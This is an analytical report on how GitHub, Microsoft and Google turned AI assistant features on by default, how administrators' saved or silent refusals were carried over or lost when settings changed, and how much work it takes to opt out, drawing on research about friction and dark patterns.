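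### Silent refusal and silent consent

Suppose an administrator at a bank looked at Copilot code review, decided against it, saw that it was already off and closed the page. Another, at a games studio, never opened the page. GitHub's settings show the policy as unconfigured for both companies.

The bank's administrator made a silent refusal, deciding against a feature that was already off and so leaving no record of the decision. The studio's administrator made no decision. While unconfigured features stayed off, GitHub in effect treated both administrators as having refused, which gave the bank what it wanted and perhaps withheld something useful from the studio. From 22 October it treated both as having given silent consent, meaning that it counted the absence of an objection as agreement.

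It is hard to fault the bank's administrator for leaving the setting alone in the spring. Selecting "Disabled" for something already disabled would have looked pointless, and it became useful only once GitHub announced that the default would change. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, warned in August about enterprises "coasting on implicit restrictions", meaning models that were off only because nobody had turned them on.

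The invented values from the previous section give an idea of how many organisations could be in the bank's position. With the default off, 84% of organisations remain unconfigured. They include 30% of all organisations (half of the 60% that do not want the feature) that looked at it and were content to leave it off. If the vendor then turns the default on, these organisations have to notice the change and act on it. If 40% of them do, as in the earlier calculation, the other 60%, or 18% of all organisations, get a feature they had considered and rejected. The true figure would probably be lower, since these administrators are likely to be more alert than average, but the vendor cannot work it out from a list of unconfigured settings.

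The same problem can arise within a single setting. Administrators can set the "effort level" of Copilot code review to Lite, Balanced or "Default", among other options. Until 28 September, "Default" meant Lite. GitHub (2026) then changed it to mean Balanced. Teams that had selected Lite kept it, but teams on "Default" moved to Balanced, including any that had left the setting there because they liked Lite.

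### A company with ten unconfigured features

A hypothetical insurer has ten eligible Copilot features unconfigured on 24 September, all off for its developers. Its administrator considered four of them earlier in the year and decided against them, but never saved that choice in the settings. Nobody has looked at the other six. In November GitHub releases two more features to all customers, and in December a preview that the insurer never configured becomes generally available.

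| What the administrator does before 22 October | Features on, 22 October | Features on, end of November | Features on, end of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Disables the four unwanted features one by one | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Sets the default to "Disabled" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets the default to "Disabled" and enables code review | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the administrator does nothing, all four rejected features turn on, along with six that nobody has assessed. Disabling the four individually keeps them off but does not stop features added later. Setting the default to "Disabled" is one recorded choice that also covers features GitHub has not yet released, and it takes no more work than disabling a single feature. An administrator who finds out in November can still select it, and the unconfigured features should turn off again, though by then developers may have connected Copilot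 to outside tools or come to rely on its reviews.

The standing refusal does not apply to models, which have their own default, so the insurer needs to change a second setting to refuse them. It also leaves in place anything an administrator has explicitly enabled, including by mistake.

### After 22 October

GitHub (2026) listed the feature default as generally available on 22 October, the planned date. On 26 October it added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to Copilot and confirmed that the model would turn on automatically unless an administrator had switched off the model default or disabled that model. On 17 November it added two coding models, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, on the same terms.

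The exclusions also worked as GitHub had described. In November, GitHub (2026) offered Claude Fable 5.2, which requires data retention, with its policy turned off, so an administrator has to turn it on even in an enterprise that accepts new models by default.

However, setting the feature default to "Disabled" may not block every new feature. Also on 26 October, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available. When Copilot asks to run a command, open a file location or visit a web address, a language model assesses the request, and those it classes as clearly safe go ahead without the developer's approval. GitHub says administrators can disable this through a separate group of "enterprise-managed settings" and does not mention the feature default, so administrators who rely on that default may need to check assisted permissions separately.

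GitHub's notices do not include the number of customers that still had unconfigured settings on 22 October, or the number that had changed the default in time. Those figures would show how many organisations received features they had not chosen, but not how many of them had left the setting alone as a way of refusing and how many had overlooked it.

### What it costs to refuse

An administrator's refusal stays in effect, but it creates work because GitHub removes old models as quickly as it adds new ones. Between 1 September and 18 December 2026, GitHub will have retired at least 26 models from Copilot, usually with about a month's notice. It suggests a replacement for each one, and since the policy took effect, eligible replacements turn on automatically where the model default is on. Where an administrator has turned the default off, developers lose the old model and get no replacement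 until the administrator approves one.

KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* lists ten of these models. GitHub retired three on 16 November and is due to retire six on 14 December and one on 18 December. Two of the old models share a replacement and one has none yet, so an enterprise that had approved all ten and wanted every suggested replacement would need to approve up to eight models if its default were off. If its default were on, it would need to approve only Claude Fable 5.2, the replacement for Claude Fable 5.

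KBY Technologies calls this a "quiet trap". The organisations most likely to have turned the default off are those that reviewed Copilot for data protection or procurement reasons, and their developers may open the list of models on 14 December and find a model missing. *What Copilot's December 14 model cutoff means for you* (Owen, 2026) adds that the cutoff may affect scripts that request a model by name more than people, who can pick another one.

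Administrators also have to repeat their approvals. When GitHub (2026) retired Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1 September, it suggested Gemini 3.7 Flash as a replacement. On 19 October, it retired that model too and suggested Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is due to be retired on 14 December in favour of Gemini 4 Hydrogen. An administrator who approved each suggestion would have approved three models in three and a half months to keep one Google model available. Anthropic's models changed even faster. On 1 September, GitHub suggested Claude Opus 4.7 as one of the replacements for older Opus models, and two days later it announced that it would retire Opus 4.7 on 2 October.

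GitHub sets this timetable itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember*, notes that Anthropic lists Fable 5 as active until at least June 2027, six months after it leaves Copilot. Customers that approved a model outside the default fare worst. Kimi K3 entered Copilot on 6 August, off by default, and will leave on 14 December without an announced successor, so a company that assessed and enabled it will have had it for about four months.

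A busy administrator could reasonably turn the default back on. That would solve the retirement problem but also allow every other eligible model that GitHub releases. The administrator could instead put the retirement dates in a calendar and review the suggested replacements a week or two before each one, which keeps the default off but adds a regular task.

### GitHub's reasons

GitHub's main justification for the model policy is that users get the latest models without waiting for an administrator. Frequent model retirements strengthen this argument. If a model lasts only a few months, a company that approves each one by hand may leave its developers without a suitable model when the administrator is ill or busy.

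GitHub can also argue that most settings left unconfigured were probably not meant as refusals. The research on storage systems and open-source software found that most users had never set the large majority of their options. If administrators treat Copilot's options the same way, many companies were going without models they would have welcomed. GitHub also gave notice, preserved the choices administrators had explicitly made and provided a single opt-out switch, so an administrator who read the notice could refuse in a few minutes.

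The retirement argument supports only part of the change. It is a good reason to enable the successor to a model that an administrator had approved. But code review and connections to outside tools replace nothing, so the argument does not justify turning them on where nobody had requested them. Wrongly enabling a model is also harder to undo than wrongly leaving one disabled, because a company cannot take back source code that developers have already sent to a provider its contracts do not allow.

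GitHub requires an explicit decision for some settings, including those for open-weight models and models that retain data. According to its policy reference, the policy that lets Copilot index code stored outside GitHub is disabled when "unconfigured", and every organisation involved must select "Enabled". But GitHub decides which settings are sensitive enough to require an explicit decision, and its customers may disagree. According to Digital Matters, the model default had already turned on Grok 4.7 for organisations that never changed the default. A company that permits only certain providers might object to Grok as much as to Kimi.

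In August, GitHub wrote that it was considering making administrators choose the model default themselves and removing the "Delegate to default policy" state, so that every policy would reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". Four weeks later it announced the feature policy, with the default again set to on for anyone who did not respond.

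## When a vendor retires, merges or narrows a setting that an administrator has used

When GitHub turned on Copilot models and features by default in 2026, it did not change those that administrators had explicitly disabled. But a saved choice isn't reliable protection, because it applies only to a particular setting, and the vendor can replace that setting, narrow it, merge it with others or launch a product that the setting doesn't control.

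When the old options do not match the new ones, the vendor must decide how to convert an administrator's saved choice. Suppose a setting allowed an assistant in one app only, and its replacement offers just "everywhere" or "nowhere". Converting the choice to "nowhere" blocks the assistant in the app where the administrator had allowed it, while converting it to "everywhere" allows the assistant in apps the administrator had excluded. The vendor could ask administrators to choose again, but it would still need to pick a setting for tenants where nobody answers.

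### Claude in Microsoft Copilot

Copilot's standard models come from OpenAI. In September 2025, Microsoft also began offering Anthropic's Claude models in a few places, such as Researcher, a Copilot agent that compiles longer reports. Microsoft has changed the controls for Claude twice, and a third change is due on 9 December 2026. The table traces these changes for an administrator who never wanted Claude. EFTA is the European Free Trade Association, which consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

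| Date | What Microsoft changed | Where Claude came on unless an administrator acted | What kept Claude off |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Offered Claude to administrators who opted in | Nowhere | Doing nothing |
| 7 January 2026 | Replaced the opt-in with a new setting | Most commercial tenants outside the EU, EFTA and the UK | Turning off the new setting |
| 4 May 2026 | Added a second setting for Excel and PowerPoint | EU, EFTA and UK tenants that had not enabled the January setting | Turning off the second setting |
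| 9 December 2026 (scheduled) | Changes the default of the January setting and removes one of its options | EU, EFTA and UK tenants with no selection, or with Claude allowed only in Microsoft 365 apps | Selecting "No users" |

The September version required administrators to accept Anthropic's commercial terms. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* quotes Microsoft's warning that its customer agreements, data-residency commitments and audit requirements did not apply to Claude. An administrator could reasonably have left Claude off because of that warning.

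In January Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that processes customer data on a vendor's behalf, and Microsoft's data protection terms then covered Claude. Microsoft told administrators in notice MC1193290, reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, that a new setting would replace the September one. The new setting appeared on 8 December 2025, which gave administrators about a month to opt out before it took effect.

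Outside the EU, EFTA and the UK, Microsoft turned the setting on for most commercial customers. The notice contains no exception for administrators who had turned down the September offer. Most of them would have declined by leaving an opt-in switch alone, the same kind of silent refusal that GitHub's customers later lost.

Microsoft set it to "off" in the EU, EFTA and the UK. Administrators there who had explicitly opted in lost that choice until they opted in again under the new terms. Microsoft did not offer the setting in government clouds.

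Microsoft justified the new arrangement as simpler and more secure, and the default as a way to offer "choice between leading AI models". Office 365 for IT Pros considers it reasonable to have asked European customers again, because the terms had changed, and suggests that Microsoft left Claude off there because Anthropic processed the data in the United States. The terms had changed for customers elsewhere too, but there Microsoft let Claude come on even if an administrator had previously said no, whereas European administrators who had said yes had to do so again to keep it on.

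Administrators lost little by refusing Claude at that stage. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, pointed out that Claude was optional and that disabling it did not affect the OpenAI model. The main loss was a set of Claude-based agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, for which Microsoft had no equivalent.

Microsoft released Claude gradually, which made it harder for administrators to check that a refusal had worked. In early February, Microsoft had not finished adding Claude to Researcher, so an administrator who saw no Claude there could not tell whether the setting had blocked it or the feature had not arrived yet.

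### A second setting for the same decision

In spring 2026 Microsoft added another control, "Copilot in M365 apps with Anthropic models", for tenants in the EU, EFTA and the UK. According to notice MC1269241, reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, it would take effect on 4 May for Excel and PowerPoint and in the summer for Word. Microsoft's reason was again to give customers flexibility in choosing a model. Anthropic would process the data outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's zone for European customers' data, but Microsoft would not store any of it outside that zone.

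According to the notice, nothing changed for tenants that had already enabled the January setting. For all others, the new setting was on by default, subject to Anthropic's available capacity. Read literally, "all others" includes tenants whose administrators had turned off the January setting. To keep Claude out of Excel, those administrators would have had to return to the same page and turn off a second setting that had not existed when they made their decision.

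It is unclear whether Claude became available in those tenants. Microsoft describes the two settings as separate, but warns on the same page that Claude is unavailable if Anthropic is not enabled as a subprocessor, which the January setting controls. Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, an article by an IT supplier, interprets this warning as a sign that the January setting overrides the newer one. The article does not conclude that European customers' documents were leaving the boundary.

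Microsoft's other statements don't resolve the matter. Its documentation gives a definite default only for tenants created after 25 March 2026, for which the second setting is on. It refers older tenants, presumably the large majority, to their notices. On 30 April, Microsoft (2026) announced in another notice, MC1296489, that Claude for editing Word documents would be off in the EU, EFTA and the UK until an administrator enabled it. But the earlier notice had placed Word under the setting that was on by default.

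An administrator who wanted to be sure had to turn off both settings. If the organisation had enabled Claude through the January setting, even for one group of employees, Microsoft locked the second setting so that nobody could change it.

### What changes on 9 December

On 5 November 2026, Lamanna announced that Claude would move into the EU Data Boundary. The post still described the setting as "disabled by default in the EU and EFTA" and invited administrators to turn it on. Nine days later, Topedia Blog told the same administrators that they had until 9 December to turn it off. Two notices cover the change, MC1546438 for the EU and EFTA and MC1546435 for the UK. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) summarises how Microsoft will treat each existing choice.

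| Selection before 9 December | Selection afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | All users |
| All users, in Microsoft 365 apps only | All users |
| Specific users and groups | Unchanged |
| No users | Unchanged |
| All users | Unchanged |

An administrator who has selected "No users" therefore doesn't need to do anything. One who never selected anything, perhaps because the setting was already off, now has to select "No users" to keep the same result.

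The outcome is less clear for an administrator who turned off the second setting in May but never touched the January one. That person has explicitly refused Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, but Microsoft may not count this as a selection in the main setting. Choosing "No users" before the deadline would remove the doubt.

Microsoft is overriding the apps-only choice. Topedia Blog explains that removing it leaves Claude with the same three options as OpenAI's models. All three determine which people may use the models, so no combination of them reproduces the apps-only option, which determined which programs could use the models.

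Suppose an accountancy firm chose the apps-only setting because it wanted Claude's help with spreadsheets but didn't want Claude in the agents that employees build for themselves. If the firm does nothing, everyone there will get Claude throughout Copilot. It could select "No users", but it would lose Claude in Excel. It could select a group of analysts, using a control that Microsoft began introducing in late April, but those analysts would have Claude throughout Copilot. Or it could accept "All users" and use a separate admin centre to keep Claude out of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, but Claude would still be in Researcher.

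With the conversion, Microsoft is treating an administrator's agreement to a limited use as agreement to a wider one. It has a reasonable argument for this. An organisation on the apps-only option already lets Anthropic process its documents as a subprocessor, so moving it to "No users" would break something that employees use. In January, however, Microsoft made European administrators who had already opted in agree again before they could use Claude at all.

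Some tenants on apps-only may also never have chosen it. The May default put Claude in Excel and PowerPoint without an administrator's involvement. If Microsoft records those tenants as "apps only", they will have gone from no Claude to Claude everywhere in seven months without anyone in the organisation deciding on it. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) advises administrators to review the configuration if they have never set it or use the apps-only option.

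### The same setting, different places

The "All users" setting will have different implications for data processing in the EU and the UK. Microsoft is moving Claude's processing inside the EU Data Boundary for customers in the EU and EFTA, which removes the objection that probably kept Claude off there in January. Lamanna promised the move by the end of 2026, but the new default applies from 9 December, so it could take effect first. An organisation that cares where its data goes should confirm that processing has moved before it leaves Claude on.

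The UK is outside the boundary, and ChangePilot notes that Microsoft has not publicly committed to processing Claude data in the UK. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, cites reporting by The Register that Anthropic will process UK customers' data in the United States. British organisations are getting the new default without the change of location that makes it easier to accept elsewhere. The UK and the EU had the same default until now, so an administrator in Manchester who reads only about the European change could wrongly assume that the data will stay in Europe.

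Advanced Claude models that require Anthropic to retain data, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, still have their own setting and stay off in every region until an administrator opts in. Constantin reports that Anthropic mostly keeps this data for up to 30 days. As at GitHub, the vendor requires explicit consent for this particular risk, but it does not require it for the location of processing in the UK.

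### A setting that covers less than it used to

Microsoft weakened the setting for pinning Copilot Chat without replacing it. "Do not pin" still keeps the Chat button out of Outlook and Teams, but it no longer affects the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The hospital in the first section lost part of its choice this way.

The change reached the EEA and Switzerland in July 2025, six months before the rest of the world. Although Microsoft was more cautious about Claude in these same countries, a European tenant doesn't always keep its controls for longer. In US government clouds, the setting now applies to a different group of programs: Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote.

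Microsoft documents the change without giving a reason. It may have narrowed the setting because it regards Chat as the main purpose of the Copilot app and sees little sense in a version without the Chat button. Even so, an administrator who had selected "Do not pin" needed to know that the setting now did less than before.

According to one passage in the documentation, nobody can unpin Chat from the app's navigation in any tenant, but a note elsewhere on the same page still describes "Do not pin" as keeping Chat out of the Copilot app. Someone who read only the note would conclude that the old choice still worked. Checking the app with a test account would be more reliable than reading either passage.

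No available setting restores the earlier result. An administrator can block the Copilot app, but by default the block covers the whole tenant, including employees with the paid Copilot licence. To keep the app for licensed employees, the administrator has to create a group of them and make the app available only to that group. Blocked employees still see the Chat button in the app.

Many administrators who selected "Do not pin" may have wanted to let employees use Chat if they looked for it, without a button encouraging everyone else to try it. In the Copilot app, these administrators can no longer hide the button and can only choose whether employees can use it.

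### Three policies into one

GitHub's plan to merge some Copilot policies raises a similar problem. On 28 August 2026, GitHub announced that it would combine the Copilot cloud agent, Copilot Chat on its website and Copilot Chat in its mobile app into one product. A single policy would replace the separate ones, and the combined product would be on by default. GitHub said the merger was meant to make Copilot more consistent, and planned to launch the product no earlier than 28 September.

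Because the cloud agent works unattended and the chat does not, a company might allow the chat but disable the agent until the company decides how to supervise it. The merged policy would prevent this. If each part has its own on/off switch, merging the three switches into one reduces the possible combinations from eight to two, all on or all off.

The merger would also change what administrators had agreed to when they allowed the chat. GitHub kept website chat data for 28 days, but after the merger it would keep that data for the life of the account, as it already did for the cloud agent. A company that had approved the chat because GitHub deleted conversations after 28 days would still see the policy set to "on", but the policy would now allow the longer storage. This matters to any organisation that deletes records on a schedule or might have to hand over old conversations in a lawsuit.

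GitHub asked administrators to review the new policy before 28 September. It appeared under the name "Copilot cloud agent (coming soon)", where someone responsible only for the chat might not think to look. Opting out would remove Copilot from both the website and the mobile app. An administrator who wanted to keep the chat with 28-day storage and no agent therefore had to either accept the whole package or give up the chat.

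In the announcement, GitHub does not explain how it would convert existing choices, such as chat enabled and agent disabled. Nor does it promise that a company that had disabled all three would remain opted out. The omission stands out because, in the same announcement, GitHub promises to respect the choice of teams that had selected the Lite effort level for code review. That setting was keeping its existing options, so respecting the choice required no conversion.

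Changes like these are more likely to disrupt a partial choice than a complete refusal. "No users" has an exact equivalent in Microsoft's new options, and "all three off" has an equivalent in GitHub's merged policy. But "only in these apps", "available but not advertised" and "chat without the agent" depend on distinctions that the vendor may stop making. Partial choices often reflect more careful thought, so an administrator who has weighed each use separately is more likely to end up with a combination that the next version doesn't offer.

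### When the product disappears

An administrator's complete refusal of an assistant can also fail if the vendor discontinues the product it applies to. Microsoft built an assistant called Copilot in Windows into its operating system. Administrators could disable it with "Turn off Windows Copilot", a Group Policy (a setting that an organisation applies to many Windows computers at once). Microsoft later replaced Copilot in Windows with a separate Copilot app.

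Tkachenko reports in *Windows Copilot now ignores its turn off policy* that the old policy has no effect on the new app. Administrators have to use PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, to remove it. Tkachenko relies on user reports and unnamed industry experts, which are weaker evidence than Microsoft's documentation would be. But the claim is plausible, because a policy written for a component of Windows would not automatically control an app that replaced it.

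Microsoft says it changed the product in response to customers' feedback and needs. Its documentation on Copilot Chat covers the removal of Copilot in Windows, but mainly advises administrators on helping employees reach the replacement for work accounts. It recommends that organisations reprogram the Copilot key, which appeared on some keyboards in 2024 to open Copilot in Windows, so that it opens the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. An organisation that wants no assistant has to consider the key separately from the old policy.

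The new consumer app poses a limited risk to company data because it accepts only personal Microsoft accounts, so employees cannot use a work account to search the organisation's files with it. They could still sign in with a personal account and paste in text from a work document. An administrator who had turned off Windows Copilot to prevent that would need to act again, because the earlier policy does not block the new app.

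An uninstall command removes only the copies of the app that exist when it runs, whereas the policy it replaces also applied to computers that joined later, for as long as it was in force. To get the earlier result back, the administrator has to remove the app from existing computers and prevent its installation on new ones.

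## How much work it takes to switch an assistant off

Whenever a vendor replaces a setting, or launches a product that an old setting doesn't cover, administrators who still object have to refuse again. How many succeed depends partly on how much work it takes to refuse. In the earlier model of defaults, *c* is the share of organisations that succeed when they try to change a setting, and its values were invented. No published study seems to have measured *c* for AI assistants. But researchers have measured how much people's behaviour changes with small amounts of friction, meaning anything that makes an action slower or harder.

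### Friction and sludge

In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), the economist Richard Thaler used "sludge" for practices that make wise decisions harder. In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler defines sludge by two characteristics: "Friction and bad intentions."

*Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) defines sludge as friction that is excessive or unjustified, even when nobody meant any harm. This avoids the need to establish bad intentions, which is hard to do from outside a company. Prices and bans are not sludge under this definition. Some friction is useful, such as a confirmation prompt before a program deletes a file.

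Sunstein proposes that companies and governments regularly conduct "sludge audits", listing the burdens they impose on people, estimating how large each one is, and removing those whose benefits don't justify them. Mills (2024), in *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits*, proposes a related audit to help regulate deceptive design.

For an administrator who wants to turn off an assistant, an auditor can look at five costs:

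- the number of steps
- the working time they take
- the knowledge needed to find and understand the right settings
- the permissions needed to change them
- the wait before a change takes effect

People tend to underestimate how much this kind of work will deter them. Sunstein describes an experiment by Tasoff and Letzler in which participants had 30 days to post a form and claim a rebate. They put their chances of doing so at about 80%, but only 31% did. Telling participants that fewer than a third of earlier groups had claimed made no difference, and neither did two reminders. When the researchers removed a requirement to print and sign a page, the share who claimed rose to about 54%. If administrators behave similarly, a shorter opt-out procedure may help more than another notice about the existing one.

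### What one extra click does

Website consent notices are convenient for studying friction because a researcher can move one button and leave everything else unchanged. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined the notices on 680 popular websites in the UK. About half had no button for rejecting all tracking, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting.

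They then tested the effect on 40 people in the United States, using a browser extension that showed consent notices during normal browsing. Each person answered each of eight versions of the notice four times. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page increased acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants stayed on the first page in 93% of their interactions. The sample was small and young, and came from a university mailing list and one researcher's acquaintances, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

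Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran a larger experiment with 563 American adults. Participants visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week. A browser extension randomly chose one of six layouts for the consent request on each new site. On the assigned sites, 24% of responses to the neutral layout were "reject all". That share was 17.8 points lower when people had to open a settings page to reject. During normal browsing, the neutral layout's share was 14%, and the settings page lowered it by 9.4 points.

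One layout hid the "accept all" button instead, and acceptance on the assigned sites fell by 46 points, from 65%. Hiding a button cut refusals by 74% in one case and acceptances by 71% in the other. It seems to have deterred either choice about equally, so the effect can't be explained by people being half-hearted about privacy. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had effects of no more than about four points.

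Only about half of the lost refusals became acceptances. Some people chose individual types of cookie instead, and others closed the notice without answering. On American websites, closing the notice usually counts as accepting, but 52% of participants believed it counted as rejecting. They were in a similar position to the bank administrator who saw that a GitHub feature was off and left the page without saving a choice.

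Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) tested manipulative designs in a decision with higher stakes than cookie choices. It offered a fictitious identity-theft protection service to people who believed their own money was at stake. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, mild versions of the designs doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive versions increased it about fourfold. The designs confused and misled people as well as adding friction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of friction.

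The same article describes a newer experiment by Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and colleagues, in which more than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic but fake video-streaming service and made six privacy choices. Depending on the version, the service preselected options, made information less visible or required extra clicks for more privacy. The researchers told half of the participants to choose the most private option every time. The University of Chicago Department of Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive* reports that this instruction gave people some protection, but the designs still led many of them to give up data. Of all the participants in these experiments, this half most resembles administrators, who often have to carry out a policy regardless of their own preference.

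The best-known commercial dispute about friction concerns Amazon Prime, a paid membership. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it had deceptively enrolled millions of people and deliberately made cancelling complicated. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, and the settlement banned it from using such practices. The amount suggests how valuable making it hard to cancel can be to a company, although we can't infer from it how many members gave up trying.

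Copilot Chat costs organisations nothing extra, so an administrator who never gets round to removing it misses the reminder that a regular charge gives a Prime member who forgets to cancel.

### An audit of Microsoft's instructions

Microsoft's published instructions for removing Copilot Chat have four numbered steps, which makes them suitable for a small sludge audit. Suppose a firm has 200 employees, 40 of them with the paid Copilot licence, and in May 2026 its administrator decides to remove Copilot Chat for the other 160. The table is based on Microsoft's instructions as they stood that month.

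| Step | Where the administrator works | Changes to make | Where the 160 can still reach Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | – | 0 | Copilot app, web address, Outlook, Teams, Edge |
| 1. Unpin Chat | Microsoft 365 admin center, Copilot settings | 1: select "Do not pin" | All the same places, though the button has gone from Outlook and Teams |
| 2. Restrict the Copilot app | Microsoft 365 admin center, Integrated Apps | 2: create a group of licensed employees; make the app available only to them | Edge, and possibly Teams |
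| 3. Restrict Copilot in Teams | Teams admin center | 2: allow the app only for licensed employees; stop pinning it for everyone else | Edge |
| 4. Restrict Copilot in Edge | Edge policies | 1: set a browser policy | None of the places above |

The 160 got Chat without any action by the administrator. The four steps to switch it off involve six changes in two administration consoles and the browser's policies. The administrator also has to check that nobody has deployed the Copilot app to the 160, and update the group whenever the firm buys or reassigns a licence.

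Microsoft doesn't state which role each step requires. In early 2025 only a global administrator, who has the widest powers in a tenant, could change the pinning setting, but now an AI administrator can too. One person probably has all the permissions needed in a small firm, but in a large one, separate teams may manage Microsoft 365, Teams and the browsers on employees' computers, and the person who wants Chat removed would have to ask each of them.

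The instructions are also hard to follow:

- The title of step 1 is "Unpin Copilot Chat and block web access", but unpinning doesn't block the web address. Step 2 does.
- One passage includes Teams among the places covered by the block in step 2, and another leaves it out.
- Step 1 removes the button from Teams, yet step 3 tells administrators to unpin it in Teams again.
- The policy in step 4 appears from its name to control an icon, but the instructions treat it as a way to block a list of sidebar apps. Elsewhere on the page, Microsoft gives a different policy for disabling Chat in Edge entirely, which also disables every other app in the sidebar.
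- Microsoft lists Word, Excel and PowerPoint among the places where employees can use Chat's agents, but none of the four steps mentions them.

An administrator who follows all four steps may therefore still not know whether Chat is gone from Word. The steps also don't remove the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft offers other controls for that, including one that uninstalls the consumer app from some computers, described in its *New IT admin policy* (2026).

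### Five attempts and a day's wait

In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *How to disable Copilot in Microsoft 365 for an organization?*, Bereket (2026) describes five attempts on 21 May to remove Copilot from a business's Office programs. Bereket first looked for a Copilot option in the programs, but there wasn't one. Bereket then turned off a privacy setting called "optional connected experiences", uninstalled the separate Copilot app, searched the admin center for a Copilot licence to remove, and blocked Copilot under Integrated Apps. Copilot still worked in Word and Excel afterwards.

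A forum moderator suggested checking two settings, including the block Bereket had already applied. About 24 hours later, Copilot disappeared from the Office programs without any further changes. Bereket wrote that Microsoft should have made the change immediate or at least warned administrators about the delay.

The day's delay also left Bereket unable to tell which change had worked, because Copilot kept running after each attempt. It was probably the block under Integrated Apps, since Microsoft recommends that method. An administrator in this position might reasonably leave all the changes in place, including harmful ones such as turning off optional connected experiences, which restricts several Microsoft 365 features besides Copilot. Another administrator might have seen Copilot still working that afternoon and reversed the block, thinking it had failed.

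This is one person's account, and people who follow the procedure successfully have little reason to post about it. But the same thing could happen to anyone who makes several changes and tests them before any takes effect.

### A shorter route by September

By September 2026 the procedure had become simpler for some organisations. Asböck reports that administrators can turn Chat off for particular users by restricting their access to the Copilot app under Integrated Apps. This also removes Chat from Teams if the organisation has moved to Unified App Management, Microsoft's newer system for controlling apps in one place.

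Once the 200-person firm had moved to the new system, its administrator could create the group and restrict the app to it, which takes two changes in one console. It is unclear whether the restriction also removes Chat from Edge, so a careful administrator would still set the browser policy, making three changes instead of six. The restriction can also produce error messages, which Asböck found in places where Microsoft had apparently overlooked its Copilot integration. Administrators can give blocked employees a link to the organisation's own explanation, which may save some calls to the help desk.

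Some of this improvement may be in clarity more than in function, since one passage in the May instructions already described the Integrated Apps block as covering Teams. Even so, an administrator who can rely on one restriction has less to learn and check.

Microsoft has also simplified its controls by removing some of them. In notice MC1454386, reproduced by itelio, it announced that two settings would no longer restrict Chat in the Microsoft 365 Copilot mobile app: one in Intune, its service for managing phones and computers, and a privacy control called "Analyze content". Employees blocked by these settings would regain access to Chat on their phones, as they had on the web and desktop. Microsoft told administrators that they did not need to do anything, but an organisation that had used either setting to keep Chat off phones would have to notice the change and restrict the Copilot app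 instead.

### The switch that support had to reveal

At Google, turning Gemini off took very few steps, but in early 2025 many administrators could not see the setting. In mid-January Google raised the price of Workspace and included Gemini in Gmail, Docs, Drive and other services by default. It offered controls for turning these features off only to customers on two expensive editions, Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus. Schoon (2025), in *Most Google Workspace admins can’t disable Gemini without talking to support*, reported that customers on other editions and some Enterprise customers found no such option in their console. Google's support staff could make the option appear.

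Lireo's *Google Workspace Admins May Need to Contact Google Support* (2025) is a first-hand account by Deborah Edwards-Oñoro, who had worked in web design and usability for more than 25 years. After reading a news story about turning off Gemini, Edwards-Oñoro looked for the option in a paid Workspace account and learned from the console that only Enterprise customers had it. About a month later, a forum discussion led to Schoon's article and the solution. Edwards-Oñoro had to answer "No" to automated questions about six times to reach a person in Google's support chat. The support agent then enabled the missing menu, and the whole exchange took less than three minutes. The agent warned that the change could take 24 hours, but the Gemini icon was gone from Gmail within three hours.

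Nearly all of the friction was in finding out that support could help, which nothing in the console suggested to customers. Measuring only the working time, which was three minutes, would have made the friction seem minimal.

In *Ability to disable Gemini Features for Customers on Business SKU*, a discussion on a Google customer forum, several people confirmed that support had enabled the switch for disabling Gemini features, but one wrote that support had in effect told them to buy a more expensive edition. Another pointed out that some older plans include no support and don't allow customers to buy it. A consultant posted instructions that supposedly made contacting Google unnecessary, but they were for the separate Gemini app and did not affect Gemini inside Gmail or Docs.

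Some customers needed Gemini to stay off for a while. The administrator of a design agency wanted time to test the features and train staff before everyone got them, and another customer had contracts that ruled out deploying AI widely.

Google still limits the switch to certain editions, according to its July 2026 documentation. The documentation lists Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, as before, along with Education Plus and two education add-ons, but no Business edition. An administrator on a listed edition needs the "Gemini Settings" privilege and can then turn Gemini on or off for all users or for chosen groups. Gmail, Calendar, Meet, Chat and Workspace Studio each have their own switch, and another covers Drive, Docs, Sheets and similar programs. Turning everything off means changing six switches on one page.

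Administrators on other editions have less precise tools. They can turn off the separate Gemini app, but this doesn't affect Gemini inside Gmail or Docs. They may be able to turn off "smart features", which users must have on for Gemini in Workspace to work, but employees would then lose any other smart features they use.

### Whether administrators cope better

Hiding a button on a cookie notice deters about 70% of the people who would have chosen it, but that finding should not be applied to an administrator making six changes in Microsoft's consoles. In the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, people spent an average of seven seconds on each neutral notice, so one more click was a large addition. An administrator expects to spend longer on a decision that affects a whole organisation, can read the documentation, and would rarely give up because of an extra page.

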